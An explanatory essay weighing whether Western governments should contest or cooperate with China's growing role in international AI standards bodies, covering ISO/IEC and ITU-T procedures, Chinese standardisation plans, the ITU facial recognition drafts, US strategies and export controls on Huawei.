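# Should the West contest or cooperate with China's role in international AI standards?

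## How AI standards are made and what China wants from them

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a product, process or test should work. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. Standards for artificial intelligence cover topics such as vocabulary, data quality, risk management and model testing. The formal international ones come mainly from two bodies, SC 42 and ITU-T. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. For decades China mainly used standards that others had written. It now sends experts to both bodies, proposes its own standards and leads groups that draft them. Western governments, companies and researchers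 disagree about whether to contest that influence or cooperate with China in writing the standards.

The shipping container is a familiar example of a standard. Manufacturers everywhere build containers to the same dimensions, so any port can lift them and any ship can stack them. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) point out in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that countries never agreed on electrical plugs, so manufacturers have to make the same goods in several versions.

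The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out of SC 42 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. It contains no dimensions and no pass mark for a model. An outside auditor can certify a company against the standard. A customer learns something from the certificate about how the company runs its AI work, but little about how any particular model behaves.

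### From proposal to publication

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) for China. Each country has one vote, whatever its size or its share of the AI industry. The rules are in the Directives, Part 1, from ISO/IEC (2026), whose new edition took effect on 5 October 2026. A country joins a committee either as a P-member, which must vote on every ballot, or as an O-member, which receives the drafts and may comment.

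Any national body can propose a new standard. It explains why the standard is needed, nominates a project leader and, if it can, attaches a first draft. The P-members then have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least five of the approving countries name experts to work on it (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members). Abstentions and "no" votes without a written justification are not counted. A country therefore cannot normally start a project with only its own experts.

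Next, a working group drafts the standard. ISO (2026) told its committees in a circular on the new rules that every project must now sit in such a group. Countries appoint the experts, who act in a personal capacity and proceed by consensus. The committee appoints a convenor to run the group for up to three years and may reappoint the same person without limit. Both the convenor and the project leader must set aside any national position. That duty is hard to enforce when a company or a ministry pays the person's salary. Efforts to influence a standard are most effective at the drafting stage, and Sheehan and Feldgoise observe that whoever writes the early drafts often has an outsized effect on the final text.

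The finished draft goes to all committee members for comment for at least eight weeks, although the chair may skip this step if the experts already agree. Every national body in the parent organisations, including those outside SC 42, may then vote on the enquiry draft and again on the final draft. According to a briefing by JSA, the Japanese Standards Association, a draft passes each vote if two-thirds of the voting P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote, the draft needs the support of 20 P-members, but 11 objections from any of the 40 voters will stop it, so blocking a standard is a good deal easier than forcing one through. The project must reach the final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year, or ISO and IEC cancel it.

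Existing documents can take a shorter route, since most of their drafting is already done. The new rules replace the old "fast-track" with an adoption process that lets an outside organisation's text become an international standard if it fills a recognised gap.

Most countries keep a "mirror committee" for each international committee, in which domestic experts review the drafts and decide how the country will vote. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, counts about 870 of them in China. The one that corresponds to SC 42 is SAC/TC28/SC42, here called China's mirror committee. A separate national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, writes China's main standards on AI safety and security.

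ITU-T's members, by contrast, are governments. Companies and research institutes can take part as a second class of member and help draft standards, but governments decide on any text that touches on regulation or policy. Government departments represent China in all three organizations, SAC in ISO and IEC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in the ITU. The United States is represented by a private non-profit body in ISO and IEC but by diplomats in the ITU. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, participants often complain that ITU-T's procedures let geopolitics drive decisions, and many companies have stopped attending its meetings or following its standards. A Chinese success in ITU-T is therefore weaker evidence of influence over industry than a success in SC 42.

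### How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies can ignore a standard that is of no use to them. Four mechanisms make ignoring it costly.

Patents are the oldest reason to seek influence over standards. If following a standard means using a patented technique, every firm that follows it owes royalties to the patent's owner, who also has products ready before its rivals do. In telecoms, large sums have depended on this. Patents matter less for standards like ISO/IEC 42001, which contains hardly anything to patent, and more for AI chips, interfaces and the protocols AI agents use to exchange messages.

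Public authorities can also promote a standard through procurement, by making it a condition of purchase without imposing it on anyone else. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, describe a Chinese case that began with a broader mandate. In 2003 Beijing planned to require WAPI, a domestically developed security protocol for wireless networks, in every wireless device sold in China. It backed down after the United States and others called this a trade barrier, and Wi-Fi prevailed there as elsewhere. WAPI is still mandatory in government departments and similar institutions.

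The WAPI dispute almost became a case at the World Trade Organization, whose rules are a third way standards gain force. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so that governments do not invent national rules to shut out foreign goods. But Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that China can pass a domestic standard through a weak international body, such as ITU-T, and then require it at home as an "international" standard, which puts foreign firms at a disadvantage.

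The last mechanism is citation in law, and the European Union has the most developed version. The EU's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, such as adequate data governance, accuracy and human oversight. European standards organisations write the detail at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites the result in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company may take another path but must then show that it meets the legal requirement, so most will prefer the standard. European bodies can also adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards, so wording that an SC 42 working group agrees on may gain legal effect in Europe.

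Some of these mechanisms expose the West to Chinese influence more than others. The importing country controls citation and public procurement, so a Chinese-drafted standard gains legal force in the EU only if European institutions grant it. Patents and trade rules affect other countries without any such decision.

### What China has said it wants

Chinese officials and companies often say that third-tier firms make products, second-tier firms make technology and first-tier firms make standards. Analysts disagree about how far the state directs standard-setting. Zhu, in a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls the Chinese system enterprise-led and state-guided, because private firms and research institutes do the drafting. SESEC (2026), the European standards organisations' expert office in China, still considers it strongly government-controlled and says officials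 influence some nominally private association standards. The two views are partly compatible, because company engineers can write the text while ministries choose the subjects. In TC260's standard on generative AI, which Zhu examined, the first security risk listed is content that violates "core socialist values", taken directly from government regulation.

**China Standards 2035** is the Chinese plan that Western writers mention most and the one with the least official standing. SAC launched it in 2018 as a research project on reforming the country's standards system. Its name recalled the industrial plan Made in China 2025, which helped to alarm some readers abroad and led others to dismiss the alarm. Zhu and colleagues call it a strategy. *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* (Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson, 2021) gives a fuller account. It describes a set of recommendations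 that favoured a larger role for industry and met fierce resistance from ministries and local standards bureaus, which stood to lose power to set standards. Beijing never fully adopted the recommendations. Their main aim was to improve how standards are made inside China.

In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Standardization Development Outline, the strategy that the project had fed into. Much of it concerns the domestic economy. Market actors are to write a larger share of standards, and the government is to set technical requirements high enough to force manufacturers to upgrade. The outline also provides for new research institutes, certification centres and more than fifty "standards innovation bases". Its international aims are less specific. They are closer alignment of standards with countries in the Belt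 and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, more dialogue with the BRICS and Asia-Pacific groupings, and more activity in ISO.

The Outline's best-known target is 85% alignment with international standards, which Sheehan and Feldgoise thought unrealistic for the foreseeable future. By the end of 2025, China's market regulator was reporting 88.9%, according to The Star's *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026). The two figures may not be comparable, because Sheehan and colleagues describe the target as a share of China's domestic standards, whereas the regulator reports the share of international standards that China has converted into domestic ones. They also warned in 2021 that officials could easily manipulate what counts as alignment. On either definition, the target is mostly about bringing Chinese standards into line with international ones.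 It helps China influence other countries only to the extent that China has already shaped the international standards.

**The 2024 guidelines on AI.** The first of these documents to deal with AI alone is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the ministry issued with three other agencies and which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. It is the main guiding document for China's mirror committee, according to SESEC (2026). The agencies set three targets for 2026:

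- more than 50 new national and industry standards;
- more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards;
- a part in formulating at least 20 international standards.

Only the last target concerns international standards, and it uses the word "participate" rather than "lead". In November 2026 the market regulator claimed, through Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), that China had led work on nearly four times as many standards as the target calls for. The rest of the guidelines is mainly a list of subjects in seven groups, ranging from terminology, chips, computing centres and large models to farming, finance and tourism. One group, safety and governance, includes testing, labels for AI-generated content, robustness, explainability and ethical review, several of which Western standards writers also work on. The supporting measures cover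 organising committees, training specialists and teaching companies to comply. Overall, the guidelines are industrial policy for the home market, with a smaller international component. Domestic progress seems to have been quick. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* gives a rough count of more than 80 national and sector standards for the mirror committee by July 2025, though this is a running total and may include older standards.

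China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, is directed at other countries. According to the summary in ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), China wants dialogue among national standards bodies, use of the ITU, ISO and IEC, and faster work on standards for security, industrial applications and ethics. It also offers developing countries infrastructure, technology and training, with a unified system of standards for computing power. The summary gives no numerical targets for standards. Zhu and colleagues connect China's turn towards the developing world with the obstacles that Chinese firms and proposals have met in the West. The plan's wording supports two plausible readings, an offer of cooperation and a search for other allies.

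Beijing published the outline of its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 13 March 2026. Its implications for AI standards became clearer in May and June, at the annual meeting of TC28, the parent of China's mirror committee. According to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), the priorities were AI agents, robots and other "embodied" AI, and computing hardware. For hardware, the aim was an "autonomous and controllable" set of standards, meaning independence from foreign suppliers. For agents, an MIIT official wanted China to align with international standards and also promote its own abroad. SAC also highlighted two sets of voluntary guidance, one on connecting AI agents and one on grading smart devices. SESEC expects documents of this type to become formal national standards, and perhaps conditions of market access, and advises foreign companies to get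 involved before that happens.

ANSI lists new draft measures on how Chinese organisations take part in ISO and IEC, and the launch in Shanghai of a World AI Cooperation Organization, an idea China had floated alongside the 2025 plan. In a call for 2026 projects that closed in October 2025, Beijing urged Chinese holders of ISO chairs and secretariats to concentrate on emerging industries and foundational standards, according to SESEC's *China Launches Call for 2026 ISO Standard Projects*. China's international ambition has therefore become more explicit since 2018, but domestic work takes up most of the pages and targets in its plans.

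### What "contest" and "cooperate" cover

"Contest" and "cooperate" each cover several policies that fare differently under the standards bodies' rules, though the Western debate often treats each as a single policy.

The harshest way to contest China's role is to exclude it. All national bodies have the right to take part in ISO and IEC committees, so a Western majority in SC 42 cannot vote China out. Governments would have to act from outside, by refusing visas, restricting what their companies may share with Chinese counterparts, or moving the work to a smaller group of allies. Allied countries could also coordinate their votes. The blocking thresholds make this effective, at least for stopping proposals, but Clingendael notes that aligning votes is officially against the rules, and it is what Western critics accuse China of doing. The mildest option is to compete inside the system with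 more experts, better drafts and stronger candidates for convenor.

The most basic form of cooperation is to keep the standards bodies open to China. They already are, so this needs no new agreement. Joint drafting goes further, because Chinese and Western experts take responsibility for the same text. One intermediate step came in March 2026, when European and Chinese data-standards committees met and agreed to hold technical exchanges twice a year, with a view to working together in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on cloud computing (SESEC, 2026). Without a vote in any standards body, governments could also agree with China on shared safety tests, meaning common methods for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

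US government support for work on international standards has backers on both sides. The Biden administration's 2023 standards strategy, which Zhu and colleagues describe as treating standards as a security issue, came with federal money for this work. Sheehan and Feldgoise, who think that shutting China out would wreck the system, also want Washington to help more Americans take part. Someone who calls for more Western experts in SC 42 may therefore hold either view. The two sides disagree over exclusion, organised voting and joint drafting.

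## The case for contesting China's influence

For much of the 2000s, Western trade officials complained that China used international standards too little. Having Chinese engineers join the international standards bodies was one way to avoid more disputes like the one over WAPI, and China had its own reasons for joining. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) traces China's growing involvement in these bodies to its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), China took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and in 668 by 2021.

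Attitudes to China's role in AI standards changed around 2018. SC 42, then six months old, met in Beijing that April. DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* warned that Chinese success there might favour government-driven technical organisations over independent civil society. In June 2020 the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *How the West could win a technological 'shadow war' with China* urged Western governments to act at the ITU, where Beijing backed Huawei while Washington left the work to companies. According to Digital Watch's *NIST research on China's role in standard setting organisations*, a US defence act signed in January 2021 ordered a study of how Chinese policy and coordination among Chinese firms affect international standards bodies. The task went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement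 and standards agency. A few months later, Chatham House's *Digital standards are key for protecting democracy* (2021) described the field as "relatively apolitical" until recently.

### The argument and its premises

The case for contesting China's role has three premises: standards give market power to those who write them, standards can carry political values, and Chinese participants answer to a party-state that directs and subsidises them. If all three are true, China's participation shifts power to Beijing unless other countries oppose it. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument.

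**Market power.** Wong and Fedasiuk write that a country that sets standards can consolidate its technological lead and give its companies an edge abroad. The usual example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Huawei has declared more patents essential to 5G than any other firm. But companies make these declarations themselves. *Geopolitics of digital standards* cites an estimate, weighted by whether the patents are actually essential, that ranks Huawei fifth, behind Ericsson, Samsung, Qualcomm and Nokia.

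For AI, Wong and Fedasiuk base their argument less on patents than on adoption. They fear that cheap Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will entrench Chinese standards as they spread. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also worries about dependence on these models. A joint report published in November compares them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well enough. Congress later had to pay to remove it. This is a serious argument about de facto standards, but it does little to support contesting China's influence inside SC 42, because votes there don't affect which model a company downloads. The joint report's first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

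The evidence that China could bring its political values into international AI standards comes mostly from its domestic rules. Wong and Fedasiuk cite a safety benchmark from a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Its "content safety" category covers "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty, history and major national policies. If an international body adopted a similar test, a model might lose marks for discussing Taiwan freely. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) raises the concern that China will define the limits of speech unless democracies act.

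The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise argues that China wants AI standards abroad to mirror the Communist Party's norms at home. It adds that any leading power tries to spread its approach, and that the United States shaped internet governance to suit its values and its companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes a more basic objection in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023). It argues that governments impose values through laws, while standards are engineering instructions that a country can decline to use. This argument is more convincing for a file format than for a safety benchmark, which has to define what counts as harm.

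**State direction.** Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* describes a system in which ministries and their institutes set strategy, and the state subsidises standards bodies and rewards companies for working on standards. ITIF accepts this premise despite its doubts about the previous one. It considers China better able than any other country to put pressure on both foreign governments and its own firms. It also notes that China's standardisation law promotes the use of civilian standards in defence. According to the Asia Society Policy Institute's *Stacking the Deck*, Beijing has become much better at winning approval for its own proposals and resisting those it dislikes.

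Not every Chinese proposal that receives state support is a state project. *Geopolitics of digital standards* treats Huawei's 5G work mainly as a business strategy for gaining market share. A company can have commercial motives and still receive state help, so state support explains the volume of Chinese proposals better than the purpose of any one of them.

China's influence varies by standards body. AEI's *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* reports that in 2021 China held more than 30% of the leadership posts in the ITU's technical committees and the United States held less than 8%, though many Western companies had stopped attending. CIRA's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022) found "small but growing gains" for China in ISO.

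Wong and Fedasiuk recommend something close to the mildest form of contesting. They want Washington, which now tends to stay away from multilateral AI governance, to take part in it and shape it. They accept that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but think Beijing will gain diplomatically from it anyway. Much of their evidence concerns UN initiatives and China's model of regulation, and rather little concerns drafts in SC 42.

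### The facial recognition drafts

Advocates of contesting China's role often cite surveillance proposals at ITU-T. In December 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, from leaked documents, that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The companies included ZTE, which makes telecoms equipment, Dahua, which makes security cameras, and China Telecom, a state-owned network operator.

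China Telecom proposed the facial recognition draft, which set requirements for using the technology in video surveillance by public bodies and private companies. *Geopolitics of digital standards* gives the fullest account. A compliant system would extract facial features from pictures and video and store them in a searchable database. It would also compare one image with another, one image with a whole library, or every image in one library with every image in another. The suggested uses included finding suspects, checking identities at hotels and airports, recognising customers, and tracing the movements of people who often appeared in a shopping mall. ITIF quotes another suggested use, comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library".

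The data requirements caused the most alarm. According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, the draft required systems to store features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. Critics linked this to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) noted that China had sent more than a million of them to re-education camps and was developing systems to identify race from faces. China also had a domestic precedent. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that IPVM, a publication covering the surveillance industry, found an ethnicity identifier in a 2017 Chinese public surveillance standard and named Dahua as a co-author.

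A separate proposal, for smart street lights, closely matched a product ZTE already sold, according to a source who worked with the ITU. The proposal is a simple example of the market-power premise.

Critics worried more about the standards being adopted in Africa, the Middle East and Asia than in Europe. The Financial Times reported that developing countries in those regions often turn ITU standards into policy, and that some were already buying Chinese surveillance equipment under the Belt and Road Initiative. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a group working on human rights online, told the paper that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write their own standards. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that China offers equipment and funding on condition that the buyer uses its standards,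 which makes those standards harder to replace later. Images from Africa could also help Chinese companies train systems to recognise darker-skinned faces more accurately, according to Biometric Update.

The draft was older than the news coverage suggested, having spent about two years in the ITU's system before the leak. ITU's *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017) shows a contribution on the subject in October 2017, and its *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017) shows that the draft entered the work programme that November. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said that ITU standards meetings had virtually no experts on human rights or data protection.

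Once governments paid attention, they had several ways to slow the draft. European critics objected that it endangered basic rights and that legislators should regulate police use of a technology. Others said that ISO and IEC were better places for the work, or that it was too early for any standard. Several member states also challenged the use of a fast-track approval procedure meant for technical texts. In 2020 the ITU-T study group responsible for multimedia moved the draft to the traditional process, which has stricter rules and gives governments more say. The group stopped work on the draft in April 2021. ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-20)* (2022) attributes the decision to "lengthy discussions involving a number of Member States".

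The victory was limited. At the same April meeting, the video surveillance experts sent three other texts forward for approval, including one on processing surveillance data close to the camera, and started four new projects (ITU, 2021). *Geopolitics of digital standards* counted 33 surveillance projects led by editors from Chinese organisations at ITU-T in the study period that began in 2017. By November 2021 ITU-T had approved 15, dropped two and was still studying 16. One standard approved in 2019 overlaps considerably with the rejected draft. It describes searching huge video collections for a person by face, clothing colour or body features.

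In December 2022 ITU-T approved another standard, this one for 5G surveillance cameras. ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022) lists Huawei, Dahua and China Telecom among its supporters. In February 2024 ITU-T approved a further text that builds directly on the 2019 standard (ITU, 2024). ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* shows that another draft was carried over into the study period that began in 2025. Western governments stopped the text that had become a scandal but let most of the less conspicuous ones through. To keep surveillance functions out of ITU standards, they would have needed people reading the drafts every year.

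### Does an ITU-T standard matter?

ITIF responds that ITU-T standards are voluntary. If the facial recognition draft had passed, the United States, Britain or any other country could have refused to use it or refer to it, and a standard that major markets reject is of little use to manufacturers. ITIF gives the example of a 2012 ITU standard on deep packet inspection, a technique for examining the contents of internet traffic. The standard raised obvious privacy concerns, and ITIF says it is unclear who uses it.

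This reply works better for rich countries than for the ones critics were worried about. A government already buying Chinese cameras may not care whether Germany accepts the standard, and ITU approval could help officials defend the purchase. Axios expected China to present that approval as a UN endorsement of how it uses its products. But the cameras would probably have sold anyway. Companies were already deploying facial recognition without the standard, and rejecting it took no product off the market.

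ITIF goes too far when it also says that human rights complaints of this kind do not arise at ISO, IEC or their joint committees, where participation is more open and industry leads the work. *Geopolitics of digital standards* points out that a joint ISO/IEC subcommittee has adopted more than 100 biometric standards, some of which probably serve surveillance systems and raise similar problems of privacy and discrimination. Still, the famous example of a threatening Chinese standard comes from ITU-T, so it is weak evidence about SC 42.

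### What American governments have asked for

Three US administrations have produced plans for AI standards, and their language about China has become blunter. In the first plan, issued in August 2019 after an executive order by Donald Trump, NIST asked federal agencies to improve their staff's knowledge of standards, fund research on measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, work more with industry and engage internationally. NIST also called for a standards coordinator across government and for officials to track foreign governments' AI standards strategies. The plan left industry to lead the drafting of standards.

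The Biden administration's national standards strategy of May 2023 covered AI and other critical technologies. It had four objectives: more research funding, wider participation, a trained workforce, and "integrity and inclusivity", which meant protecting the process from undue influence and working with allies. In 2024 NIST awarded $15 million to ASTM International, an American standards organisation, for a centre to support this work.

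Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the most openly adversarial. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes its instruction to use America's position in standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The plan criticises Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, four years after ITU-T had dropped the best-known draft. Most of its standards tasks, however, are domestic and do not require a contest with China. NIST is to bring experts together on national standards for fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, lead work on responding to AI failures, and share the lead on standards for secure data centres. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council is to recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data.

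In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, proposed grants to help small and medium-sized American AI companies take part in international standards work. The grants would address a practical problem, since a start-up gains little by sending an engineer to years of meetings that benefit the whole industry. The commission also wanted a coalition of democracies to coordinate on technology, including standards.

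According to ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025), the commission, which advises Congress, wanted the United States to lead international standards for autonomous systems, including humanoid robots, industrial automation and drones. These technologies overlap with China's priorities for "embodied" AI. The commission also proposed mandatory cybersecurity standards for Chinese-made autonomous systems in American critical infrastructure. Washington could impose those standards without winning a vote in an international standards body.

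The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", the whole chain from chips to finished models. The report was published on 18 November 2026 and contains 30 recommendations, ten of them priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Like the House report on open-weight models, the chapter places the contest well beyond standards committees.

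### The allied route

The United States has one vote in SC 42, so any organised effort to contest China's influence there needs allies. In 2020 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and partner institutes in Germany and Japan proposed that leading democracies form a technology alliance to coordinate on standards, supply chains, investment and export controls. Governments used several smaller arrangements instead.

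The most ambitious effort was the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, launched in 2021 with a working group on technology standards. It produced a joint roadmap on evaluating trustworthy AI in December 2022 and a shared list of 65 AI terms in 2023. The two sides also set up a channel to share information about new international standards proposals. This preparation was useful because delegations that define "bias" or "robustness" differently will struggle to support the same draft. But the council could not adopt standards itself, and it has held no ministerial meeting since April 2024.

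The G7's contribution began under Britain's presidency in 2021 with a ministerial declaration, whose annex Chatham House describes as a framework for collaboration on digital technical standards. In its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, part of the Hiroshima process, the G7 asks companies to support the development and use of international technical standards. The code does not specify which standards or commit governments to vote together. The 2025 US Action Plan lists the G7 among international bodies whose AI proposals displease Washington.

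In May 2023, the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) published principles supporting open, industry-led and consensus-based technology standard-setting. The four countries had also started a network to share information about standards work. Neither amounts to a joint programme for SC 42, and the leaders' summit planned for India in 2025 did not take place that year.

Allies have been more effective when opposing a specific proposal. Chatham House notes that Britain, Norway and several EU members have coordinated against Chinese proposals at the ITU. In 2019 Huawei and others proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic architecture, to an ITU-T advisory group. Engineers objected that it was incompatible with existing networks and duplicated work elsewhere, while others feared it would make monitoring users easier and give governments more central control. ITIF says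 that China used technology projects to build support in Africa, and that Washington acted only after companies warned it late in the process. The United States, the EU and other countries then blocked New IP together.

Huawei had broken no written rule, according to *Geopolitics of digital standards*. Its opponents used the same procedures and did not need to exclude it. Their motives went beyond rights. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* says that Western governments officially acted to protect privacy and personal data, but that companies' growing influence over public standards was also at stake. Both campaigns at the ITU were defensive, and a coalition also has to find engineers who can write better drafts than the ones it stops.

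## The case for working with China

People who want to keep working with China on standards support similar policies, but they often disagree about China itself and rely on different evidence. Some think the threat is exaggerated. American trade associations tend to take Chinese competition seriously but want open standards bodies, because their members do well in them. Some AI safety researchers argue that rivals can agree on definitions and tests for dangerous systems even if they trust each other on little else.

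### Is the threat overstated?

Naomi Wilson's *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* responded to the alarm about that project while its results were still unpublished. Wilson, who worked on Asia policy for the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, argues that Beijing writes such plans largely for a domestic audience. Wilson compares the earlier Made in China 2025 to a motivational speech before a game, and calls proclamations like China Standards 2035 "part inspirational, part aspirational, and part chest-puffing propaganda". Beijing cannot make engineers elsewhere use Chinese standards, even if it sets a target for how many become international ones.

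Later events partly support this. Beijing never fully adopted the project's recommendations, but its international aims have since become more explicit. Propaganda can also have money behind it, and Wilson acknowledges that the Chinese government pays companies for contributions to standards bodies.

Those payments reward quantity. According to ITIF's *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023), some Chinese participants at ITU-T have pasted in material from the internet or split one proposal into several. Many don't defend the result in the meeting, because their aim was only to submit it. ITIF also cites a study of 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards, which found that contributions from Chinese latecomers were significantly less likely to succeed than those from established firms. The study linked success to experience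 and reputation, which both grow with time, so its finding is a poor guide to how Chinese firms will do over the next decade.

Sheehan and Feldgoise offer a more general reason for calm. Anyone who wants to force through a bad standard must get it passed and then get it adopted. In a committee that works by consensus, one country cannot simply overrule the others, and each extra participant dilutes its vote. SC 42's blocking threshold makes it hard to pass a bad standard there. Even if one passes, companies can ignore it, which Sheehan and Feldgoise consider the more important safeguard. A committee that cannot agree may also publish several options and let buyers choose, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did.

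How well that safeguard works depends on the technology and on who decides. A company can drop a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 without breaking any product. But telecoms equipment has to connect to other equipment, and Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that firms would struggle to abandon an agreed 5G standard. Protocols for AI agents could be similarly hard to abandon, because an agent that cannot exchange messages with other companies' agents is much less useful.

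Law can stop the market from filtering out bad standards. Suppose an SC 42 working group agreed on a weak robustness test, and the test became a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Companies would then have a reason to prefer the easier test, and Europe's protection would depend on the experts and officials who had to approve the text first. The market also can't filter out a bad standard that a government makes compulsory, as China does with some of its own standards.

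The two-hurdle argument is therefore strongest for voluntary standards on how companies manage AI, and weaker for protocols and for tests that regulators adopt. Sheehan and Feldgoise still want a wide survey of people who take part in standards work, and say that more reports of successful manipulation would justify a much stronger response.

### What open bodies do for Western industry

A second argument for openness is that it serves Western interests. According to ITIF, American firms gain influence by sending experienced people who write good drafts early. A committee chair can set the agenda and put a rival's item at the end of a long meeting, but cannot make a proposal pass. The countries with the best engineers and the most practice therefore have little to gain from excluding China.

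The main obstacle to taking part in standards work for many American firms is cost. Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021), in *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards*, cite an estimate of $300,000 a year for one engineer who writes proposals and travels to meetings. They read the comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, most of them trade associations, sent to NIST for a study Congress had ordered. Few alleged that China was breaking the rules, but more than half thought its political system pushed companies to participate more than the market alone would. Twelve wanted Washington to subsidise American participation through grants or a wider research tax credit.

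Four of the associations supported having the government try to change the standards bodies' own rules, while three opposed it, fearing that American intervention would damage the bodies' reputation for impartiality. Sheehan and Feldgoise later also proposed faster visas, so that more meetings could take place in the United States. Refusing visas to Chinese experts is one of the few ways to exclude them, but it would drive meetings away.

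Companies also want fewer competing sets of rules. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and say that firms no longer know which ones to follow. One remedy is for several countries to write the same standard into their regulations. If China and its partners built a separate system, a company selling in both markets would have to test and document its products twice. Google's philanthropic arm funded their paper, and large exporters would gain most from this remedy.

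The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) stays in close contact with China. Its summer 2026 China newsletter, published in English and Chinese, lists comments it submitted on a draft Chinese code of practice for association standards (ANSI, 2026). Chinese associations write many of the documents that later become national standards, so early comments may help American firms that sell there. ANSI's members also learn of Chinese rules before those rules affect their sales.

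### What happened when Washington listed Huawei

The best evidence about excluding China comes from an American policy with a different purpose. In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce added Huawei to the Entity List, its export blacklist, which meant American companies needed a licence to share controlled technology with it.

These controls exempt published information, including finished standards. But working groups spend their time on unpublished drafts, test results and arguments about why one design is better than another. An American engineer who answered a Huawei engineer's question might therefore have made an illegal export. According to Feldgoise and Sheehan, many companies read the listing as a ban on standards work wherever Huawei was present, and stopped attending those groups.

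The Commerce Department tried to repair the damage in June 2020 by letting companies share some less sensitive technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, if they did so to develop a standard. Ten of the 15 organisations that wrote to NIST called this insufficient. The exemption covered only Huawei, although the department had added other Chinese companies to the list in October 2019, including the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. An American company in an AI working group could easily meet one of them. The associations asked for an exemption that covered all standards work with every listed company.

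They got much of this in September 2022, when the department extended the exemption to all organisations on the list and added software. In July 2024, more than five years after the Huawei listing, it revised the provisions again to keep worries about compliance from discouraging American participation.

ITIF reports that companies outside American jurisdiction meanwhile took the places American firms had left, and that some standards bodies moved to Europe or elsewhere to avoid legal trouble. It also reports that several Chinese firms started parallel projects at home, many of them closed to foreigners. Beijing accused Washington of hypocrisy, and ITIF thinks the charge is partly fair.

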